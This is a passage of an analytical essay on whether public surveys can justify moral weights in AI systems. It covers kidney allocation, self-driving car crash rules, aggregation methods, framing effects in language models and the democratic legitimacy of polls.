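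This second result matters more for a public consultation on transplant rules, where hospitals and patients' groups know what is at stake, than for the Moral Machine, whose players had little reason to think that they were programming a car. The mathematics assumes that people report weights directly and that everyone in a group holds the same views, but Feffer and colleagues argue that varied opinions within groups would not remove the problem.

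Of the alternatives they examine, Feffer and colleagues view random dictatorship most favourably. The program follows one randomly chosen person, so a 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding, and nobody gains by lying. They don't present it as a full solution, and they cite economists who think it leaves too much to chance. The effect also depends on how often the program draws a person. If it draws again for every case, the minority would decide about 30% of the disputed cases, but if it draws only once, when it is installed, the minority would have a 30% chance of deciding all of them. Taking the median of each weight also removes the incentive to lie, but in the paper's two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest.

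*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) describes voting rules meant to give minorities their share of a series of decisions without relying on chance. Roughly, a group that makes up 20% of the voters and always agrees should get its way in at least 20% of the decisions. Under ordinary majority voting, a united 51% can win every time.

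One study fitted a separate model to each of 197 countries' Moral Machine answers and had the models vote in 100 rounds, with options chosen to provoke disagreement. It also trained one combined model on the same number of answers from every country. The combined model picked the same option as a simple vote count in 84% of rounds, so training on balanced data had not produced a balanced compromise. Proportional voting rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries.

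A proportional rule, however, doesn't distinguish a minority opinion from a badly fitted model, and gives both their share of decisions. It may also treat two identical patients differently because one group has already had its turn to decide. That is easier to defend when a department hires staff, one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, than when a hospital chooses who gets a kidney.

### Remedies and what they assume

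A designer can randomly give respondents different wordings and average the results. This removes the framing error only if the wordings' errors cancel out, which nobody can check without already knowing the right weight. Comparing the results is safer. If one wording gives 0.30 per child and another gives 0.50, the program can treat a case as settled when both weights favour the same patient. With the invented distribution of gaps, two weights that differ by 0.4 would favour the same patient in almost 90% of pairs.

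Repeating the survey on several days averages out slips and passing moods, but not a framing error that every session shares.

The program could also store a range for each weight instead of a single number. With a range of 0.30 to 0.50 per child, two children are worth between 0.60 and 1.00. A patient who gains 12 more life-years than a rival with two more children wins at both ends of the range, while a patient who gains 8 more could win or lose depending on the weight used. The method works only if the range contains the right weight. The usual margin of error covers only chance variation, so a survey of a million people would produce a range of almost zero width even if the question was very misleading. A useful range has to include results from surveys with other wordings, answer formats and dates.

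When a weight is given as a range, robust optimisation picks the option whose worst-case result is best. In the example with 8 life-years, A's advantage is worth 0.80 and B's is worth at least 0.60, so the program picks A. This is cautious in one sense, but it puts parents at a disadvantage. B loses because the survey measured the weight per child less precisely than the weight per life-year, and other parents would lose close cases for the same reason.

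Johnston and colleagues tested a robust method in their survey on hospital beds. The program recommended one of 25 policies based on people's answers. The policies differed in features such as total life-years saved and the survival rates of six age groups. Of the 155 participants who preferred one of the two recommendations, 94 chose the policy based on answers to robustly selected questions and 61 chose the one based on answers to random questions. This result supports selecting questions robustly, but it doesn't show that planning for the worst case gives better recommendations, because the program planned that way with both sets of questions.

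The method allows for inconsistent answers but assumes errors are independent. In the experiment, the total error it allowed for rose with the square root of the number of questions, reaching about 0.57 after ten. A framing error of 0.10 on each of those ten questions could add up to 1.00, well beyond that allowance.

Finally, the program could refer close cases to people, though this wouldn't work for decisions that must be made immediately, such as those of a car with failed brakes. To guard against a shift of 0.4 in either direction, the program would have to refer every case with a gap below 0.4, which is 21% of cases in the invented distribution. For a shift of 0.9, it would have to refer 45%. Referring cases because they are close assumes that people decide them better than the program does, but in the kidney studies people's answers were least stable on such pairs. A better reason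 for referral is that a doctor may know something important about a patient that the program's features leave out.

### When a language model applies the weights

A language model's judgment can depend on the wording of the description it is given, even if its instructions never change, whereas a kidney program that multiplies and adds always gives the same result for the same numbers.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with a statement that he should rob the store, or with one that he should not. Across all the dilemmas, four small open-weight models mostly disagreed with both versions, rejecting "should" 76% of the time and "should not" 77% of the time.

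The larger commercial models were usually steadier. In the robbery case, however, the American ones agreed 40% of the time with the statement that the man should rob the store, and disagreed 98% of the time with the statement that he should not. Someone who thinks the robbery is permissible but not required could consistently reject both statements. Elkins and Chun had people read 198 of the answers to check for this view, and only one answer expressed it.

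The same check showed that the yes-or-no scores exaggerate the problem. Of 102 answers scored as support for the action, 39 did not really support it, often because the model's reasons contradicted its stated choice. The models also had to choose before giving their reasons, and reasoning first seems to help. The largest difference between wordings was 47 percentage points for one version of Grok 4.1 and 20 for the version that reasons first. None of the 16 models was completely stable, though newer ones may do better.

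*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that new framings of the same facts changed 28.6% of models' decisions on average, in cases that included moral dilemmas and choices between patients. Ordinary paraphrases alone changed about 18% of decisions in the three small, older models studied most closely. Descriptions that stressed particular values had the clearest effect, changing 36% to 47% of decisions, while more vivid descriptions had no more effect than paraphrases. Hwang and colleagues wrote the value-laden versions to favour the option that the model had originally rejected, so everyday changes of wording would probably have less effect. They found similar patterns in larger and commercial models.

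Neither study gave the models a fixed moral weight to apply, so it is untested how much a rule such as "one child counts as much as four life-years" would make their decisions more consistent. A designer can avoid part of the risk by having ordinary software do the calculation. But if a language model first converts a doctor's notes into the numbers the software uses, the wording of the notes can still affect who gets the kidney.

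## Whether survey results can justify a rule for AI

A kidney program could get the same weights from every wording of a survey, on every day and in every country, and still give kidneys to the wrong patients. The surveys wouldn't show that one child should count for as much as four life-years, only that people consistently want it to.

### From what people say to what a program should do

Philosophers call this gap the is-ought problem. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate it with the argument that few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical. The premise describes how people behave and the conclusion is about how they ought to behave, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true. An argument from a survey to a rule for cars has the same fault:

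1. Most respondents want a self-driving car to spare the younger of two people.
2. Therefore, self-driving cars ought to spare the younger of two people.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, complains that researchers often move, without noticing, from describing people's moral opinions to prescribing rules. When they rate a car's ethics by how often its choices match the average Moral Machine player's, they are only measuring agreement with the players. Some of the Moral Machine's designers proposed the voting-based car system in 2017, a year before the results appeared. LaCroix mistakenly dates the proposal to a month after the results and takes it as evidence that the designers made the same move. Noothigattu and colleagues presented the system as a way to make decisions when nobody knows the correct principles. They didn't claim that a vote finds the moral truth, so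 they needed some other reason to follow it.

Someone who doubts that moral facts exist could reply that public acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts surveys as the right tool for measuring acceptability, but objects when researchers present the result as a fact about ethics. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) suggest talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because people then have to ask whose values they mean.

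The argument becomes valid if its defender adds a premise that links the survey to the rule. Kim and colleagues consider a very broad one, that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people show, and reject it because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. A designer can leave out the bad examples, but then needs another principle to decide which examples are bad. The Moral Machine, for instance, left out race. That was a mistake if cars ought to reflect whatever people prefer, so if the designers were right to leave it out, they were relying on a moral principle that didn't come from the survey.

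Narrower premises avoid this objection.

| Argument | Premise linking the survey to the rule | What the survey would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | If many people independently judge a rule to be right, it probably is | Competent, independent judgments |
| Democracy | People should govern the systems that affect them | A decision by those people |
| Acceptance | A rule that the public won't tolerate will fail | A forecast of what the public will tolerate |
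| Compromise | When people can't agree, the rule should be fair to every side | Each side's position and what is at stake for it |

Whether survey results can justify a rule for AI depends partly on what the answers mean. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, compares two disagreements. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, they need a compromise because there is no fact to discover. Moral disagreement could be treated in either way, or settled by applying a moral theory regardless of what people say. Robinson argues that choosing among these approaches is best seen as a question of moral risk. Survey answers are ambiguous in the same way, since someone who picks patient A may believe that A has the stronger claim or may just feel more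 sympathy for A.

### Many judgments as evidence

The evidence argument usually relies on a theorem named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the voters' errors are independent. If an odd number n of voters each have a probability p of being right, the chance that the majority is right is:

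Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n / 2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. When p is above 0.5, the sum approaches 1 as n grows, so the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

A framing error shared by all respondents breaks the independence condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each respondent has a 60% chance of being right after reading a fair wording and a 45% chance after reading a misleading one. The survey designer can't tell the two wordings apart and has a 20% chance of having picked the misleading one.

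| Respondents | Chance of a correct majority, wording certainly fair | Chance of a correct majority, wording possibly misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 81% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 80% |

The last column levels off at 80% because everyone reads the same wording. If the wording misleads one respondent, it probably misleads others too, and surveying a million people is then no more reliable than surveying a thousand.

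Steingrüber and Baum (2025) say in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that real groups almost never satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Mathematicians have proved versions with weaker assumptions, but anyone who uses them still has to show that those assumptions hold for the survey in question. Competence is the hardest to show, because there is no list of correct moral answers to check responses against. If p, the probability that a respondent is right, is below 0.5, the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong.

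Agreement across cultures may reflect a shared prejudice rather than competence. Moral Machine players in all 130 places with enough data favoured people of high social status, but few ethicists would take this as evidence that an executive's life matters more than a homeless person's. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, count cross-cultural agreement in an intuition's favour as long as nobody has traced the intuition to a bias, but they also point out that the view that women should be subordinate was once almost universal.

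The theorem also applies to experts. Eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 92% of the time, compared with 84% for 101 members of the public who are each right 55% of the time. But nobody has shown that moral experts are that much more accurate than the public, and professional philosophers were as susceptible to order effects as other academics. Steingrüber and Baum add that the argument requires a correct answer to exist, but many people turn to public opinion because they doubt there is one.

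Perfectly stable weights would remove the framing problem from the evidence argument, but the competence problem would remain, because a shared prejudice makes respondents' errors dependent just as a shared wording does. Instability is more informative than stability, because when two wordings of the same facts produce opposite majorities, at least one majority must be wrong, while two matching majorities may both be wrong.

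### Whether a poll authorises anything

People may be entitled to decide how a system treats them even if they decide badly. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. If an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, its designers are imposing their values on the customer. That isn't coercion if the customer can easily use another assistant or walk to a shop, but it could be if everyone has to shop through that assistant.

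By this test, a chatbot with several competitors needs less public authority behind it than a national transplant system does, because American patients can't switch to another waiting list with different weights. Pedestrians can't choose which rule an approaching car follows, either.

However, an opinion poll lacks most of what gives a vote its authority. In an election, every citizen may take part, knows that the result will count, and can campaign beforehand and vote differently next time. In a survey, researchers choose the question and often the respondents, who may not know how their answers will be used. Moral Machine players, for example, were playing a game, and nobody had told them that their answers might be used to make rules for cars.

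*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy also requires that people can object to a system already in use and withdraw their consent, which a one-off survey doesn't allow. The American lung policy did better in one respect, since the public could comment on the first set of weights before they took effect. But the weights had force because the network's board had adopted them. The 196 people who took part in the original exercise could only advise the network.

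The same disagreement has arisen over Anthropic's experiment with a constitution written with public input. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is optimistic, arguing that outsiders can understand and debate written principles more easily than thousands of ratings, and that the model trained on the public's principles performed at least as well as the one trained on the company's. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues that transparency is not the same as democratic authorisation, and that the experiment makes matters worse because it showed that public input was possible and would lead to different principles. Both can be right, since people can criticise published principles without having the power to vote them out.

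Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that neither crowdsourced judgments, training on human feedback, nor written constitutions give an AI's controversial outputs enough political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for building values into a system, and that the values could come from either experts or a democratic process. That correction is fair, but it also means that a company can't call its system democratic just because it trained the system on many people's answers.

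Any democratic procedure also needs its own justification. Somebody has to decide who may vote, on what question and by what rule, and people who disagree about ethics may disagree about those choices too. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem and favour some mixture of expert judgment and public participation.

The stability of survey results matters least to this argument, because a poll does not make law even if it gives the same result every year. A law is valid because it was passed, so it remains valid even if the margin was narrow and opinion shifts the following month.

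### What the public will tolerate

The acceptance argument is the most modest. Awad and colleagues made roughly this claim for their data when they wrote that policymakers may overrule the public but should expect a backlash. The argument still needs the moral premise that the technology is worth having, but that premise is easy to grant if self-driving cars prevent many accidents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and that an ideal crash rule would save another five people. If that rule put off 2% of users, about 20 more people would die each year, far more than the five it would save. A designer who cares only about saving lives would then have a good reason to choose a worse but more popular rule.

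Moral weights are a poor guide to what people will tolerate, though. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey by members of the Moral Machine group in which 76% of participants wanted cars to save the most lives. But when participants rated their willingness to buy a car on a scale up to 100, they gave a median rating of 19 to one that would sacrifice its passengers and 50 to one that would protect them. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required the kind that sacrifices its passengers.

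People may also accept a rule that doesn't match their preferences. Someone may choose to save the child in a crash scenario and still be content with a car that ignores age. To forecast a backlash, researchers would have to describe a whole rule and ask whether people would use, buy or protest against a car that followed it. If the answers were perfectly stable, the acceptance argument would be quite strong. But it could only rule out unworkable rules, without showing that any of the others was right. It would apply just as well if the public insisted on racist cars, so it needs moral limits from another source.

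### Compromise, and whether preferences are the right target

If people will go on disagreeing, a designer might give up on finding the correct rule and look for one that is fair to everybody. The simplest method is to add up everyone's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi gave this method a mathematical defence in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the program's, obey the standard rules of rational choice, that everyone holds the same beliefs about the facts, and that the program prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. The program's score for an option x must then be a weighted sum of individual scores:

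U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi's theorem gives weights to people, not to features such as life-years. It assumes that people have rational preferences. Some people now choose one act and then give a number that implies the other is better, so perfectly stable answers would make that assumption more believable. But the theorem doesn't determine how large each person's weight should be. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who didn't know which person they would be should count everyone equally. As the voting examples showed, an average can also give a minority less than its share.

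In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that adding up preferences is usually the wrong aim. They say people construct preferences from their values, reasons and norms, so preferences can inform us about these but not adequately replace them. They imagine asking chatbot users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, and a majority rule would then allow it, even though the users were asked only about their own enjoyment and other people own the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

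An alternative proposal would align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people concerned negotiate and could all reasonably accept. An assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, and a car would follow the rules of the road. Survey questions about which patient should get a kidney would then matter less than questions about which allocation rules people could accept, even if they were the patient who didn't get it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers a way to make this practical. Because real negotiation takes a lot of time and effort, a system can use less demanding methods that approximate what people would agree to. Surveys could be one such method, as long as someone occasionally checks them against actual negotiations.

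For kidney allocation, the proposal postpones the difficulty, because people may agree that a fair system should consider both urgency and benefit but still have to settle how many life-years outweigh a year of waiting. Robinson similarly doubts appeals to what people would agree to under ideal conditions, because people can disagree about what those conditions are and whether the imagined agreement matters.

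*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training on preferences aims at the preferences people had when the developers collected the data, which may since have changed. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a person's preferences also exist at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and it is unclear which should have authority. Repeating a survey wouldn't settle this, since a person can consistently want cigarettes and just as consistently want to quit.

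Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, accept that preferences are the wrong target but distrust negotiation as the remedy, because a fair procedure may endorse harmful values if the participants hold them. They want AI systems to aim at competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the public prefers. This is a serious objection to any purely procedural view, but their limits are of little help in choosing moral weights. A kidney program can be accurate, honest, lawful and competent whether it uses a weight of 0.30 or 0.50 per child. Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs open, although designers turned to surveys to settle them.

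### Public views as one input

Savulescu and colleagues take a middle position. They quote the philosopher John Harris, who called the Moral Machine work "useless", and agree that a majority shouldn't decide ethics. But they argue that ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few", because moral theories conflict and philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases.

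Their method adapts reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. In the collective version, researchers first screen survey data for framing effects, order effects, unrepresentative samples and prejudice. Policymakers, ethicists and other experts, ideally with help from citizens' juries, then check which of the remaining preferences fit the leading ethical theories. There is a strong case for basing policy on a preference that fits several theories, but none for using one that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. The resulting policy still has to go through the ordinary democratic process.

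The table shows how three Moral Machine preferences fare when Savulescu and colleagues apply the method.

| Feature | Players' preference | Strict Kantian equality | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | save more | equal chances for all | save more | save more |
| Age | save the young | ignore | save the young | save the young if the gap is large |
| Gender | save women | ignore | ignore | ignore |

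Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, and contractualists ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. The method rejects using gender to decide whom to save and strongly supports saving more lives. Age is harder to settle, and the reasons for favouring the young aren't only utilitarian. *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* cites Harris's own "fair innings" argument that resources should go towards giving everyone a reasonable lifespan, which he first put at around 70 years.

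The screening is a good idea, but Savulescu and colleagues don't apply it strictly enough. They conclude that the Moral Machine data probably don't just reflect framing effects, partly because players who read the descriptions answered much like those who only saw the pictures. The bigger problem was that players couldn't choose to ignore age. When that option was offered, support for it varied widely with its wording, so Savulescu and colleagues shouldn't have accepted the players' preference for the young without a warning.

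Counting how many moral theories support a rule has a weakness much like the one in Condorcet's theorem, because the theories may not be independent. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that people who don't know who they will be often choose much as a utilitarian would. If so, utilitarian and contractualist support for the same rule amounts to less than two independent confirmations. The result also depends on which theories are counted.

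The method also gives surveys the most influence where they are least reliable. Public opinion makes little difference when the theories agree, but when they conflict, Savulescu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the theories that better match the public's views. On age, the survey could therefore change the result. If survey answers were perfectly stable, this problem would disappear, and the method would be the best of these ways to use a survey, because public opinion would count but would not be the only consideration.

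### The German ban on weighing personal features

German law forbids autonomous vehicles to weigh human lives by personal characteristics, and no survey result can override that. The 2017 code of Germany's ethics commission had already said that in unavoidable accidents any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, is "strictly prohibited", but the code was only advice. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made the main point binding for cases where a vehicle can't avoid endangering one human life or another.

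Age is the most obvious issue on which the law might conflict with public opinion, but the survey results differ. Most answers favoured the child in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues but not in Bigman and Gray's, and neither was designed to represent German voters.

But if a perfectly stable survey found that 80% of Germans wanted cars to spare the young, the case for the ban would be that rights protect people from being outvoted. An elderly pedestrian has the same claim not to be run over as anyone else, and that claim would offer no protection against a majority if it depended on the majority's approval. To protect that right, the ban sets the weight of age to zero, because even with a weight of 0.05, a large enough age gap could decide who dies.

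The objection to these limits is that whoever chose them may have chosen badly. Savulescu and colleagues argue that strict equality would require a coin toss between saving one person and saving five. In a study they cite, only 2 of 109 people wanted that. The German code is somewhat less strict, since it allows programming that generally reduces the number of injuries. But its ban on considering age would still apply to a car choosing between a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old, and reasonable people can think that is a mistake.

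The ban has more democratic legitimacy than a survey weight. A commission appointed by the transport ministry drafted the principle, elected representatives made it law, and voters can replace those representatives. But voters can't change all of the ban's basis, because the German constitution protects human dignity from any parliamentary majority. This limits self-government, a loss that supporters of constitutional rights accept because they don't trust every future majority.

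It doesn't follow that every AI system should ignore age. American lung transplant policy gives extra points to patients under 18, and there are medical reasons to treat children differently that don't apply to pedestrians. A ban on one feature can also fail if another feature stands in for it. A kidney program that gave no weight to age would still favour younger patients if it counted life-years gained, since they usually have more to gain. Whoever sets the ban has to decide whether that is discrimination or just a consequence of caring about how much good a transplant does.

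### Whose answers count

Even a perfectly worded survey gives different weights depending on whom researchers ask. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, studied a normative parameter in a car's vision system. The system might estimate a 60% chance that part of an image is street and a 40% chance that it is a dog. If missing a dog is twice as bad as seeing one that isn't there, treating the object as street has an expected loss of 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, and treating it as a dog has an expected loss of 0.60 × 1 = 0.60. The car should therefore treat it as a dog, although street is more likely.

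For a pedestrian, the rule is to assume that somebody is there whenever the estimated probability exceeds:

1 / (1 + r)

where r is how many times worse it is to miss a person than to brake for nothing. With invented numbers, passengers who dislike sudden braking might put r at 9, so the car would react to anything with more than a 10% chance of being a person. Pedestrians might put it at 99, which lowers the threshold to 1%.

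Chan and colleagues collected 5,045 public judgments of how bad it is when a car's system mistakes one object for another. People answering as passengers gave clearly different judgments from people answering as other road users, and the differences affected how reliably the system detected pedestrians at a dangerous distance. Chan and colleagues don't recommend using the results in real cars. But the usual method, picking whichever object is most likely, already treats all mistakes as equally bad, so designers who leave the public out are still making a moral choice.

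Carmakers have a commercial reason to listen to buyers, who are mostly future passengers. A democratic argument would support listening to everyone who uses the road. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give extra weight to the people a system could harm most, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm. That makes sense for judging how bad a harm is, but less sense for dividing a scarce good. Patients on a kidney waiting list know what waiting is like, but each of them also gains from a rule that favours patients like themselves.

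One advantage of surveying the general public is that most people don't know whether they will ever need a kidney, or how old they will be if they do. This puts them closer to the impartial position that contractualists imagine. They also come nearest to representing future patients, who can't yet answer a survey as patients because they are still healthy or haven't been born. Opinions may change before those patients need a transplant, so people who can't take part now are owed at least a regular chance to revise the weights later.

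### Whether deliberation adds authority

People who have heard the evidence and the opposing arguments seem better placed to judge than people clicking through a game. They come closer to what the philosopher John Rawls called competent judges, who are impartial, know the relevant facts, understand the interests at stake and try to overcome their prejudices. This strengthens the evidence argument, unless the briefing introduces a shared error.

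The claim that a deliberative panel has authority is harder to defend, because nobody elected its members and the people outside it never heard the arguments. Even among participants in America in One Room, most new opinions had faded within ten months. A panel can indicate what the public might think under better conditions, but the public hasn't agreed to be bound by its conclusions.

Steingrüber and Baum list deliberation and selection by lot among the procedures that can be democratic, and a legislature could give a panel the power to set weights. The panel's authority would then come from the legislature's decision, and it could give an ordinary survey authority in the same way, however unwise that might be. British Columbia had a citizens' assembly propose a new voting system but left the decision to voters. The assembly spent months on the design, and the government put it to a referendum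 in 2005. About 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed, so the old system stayed.
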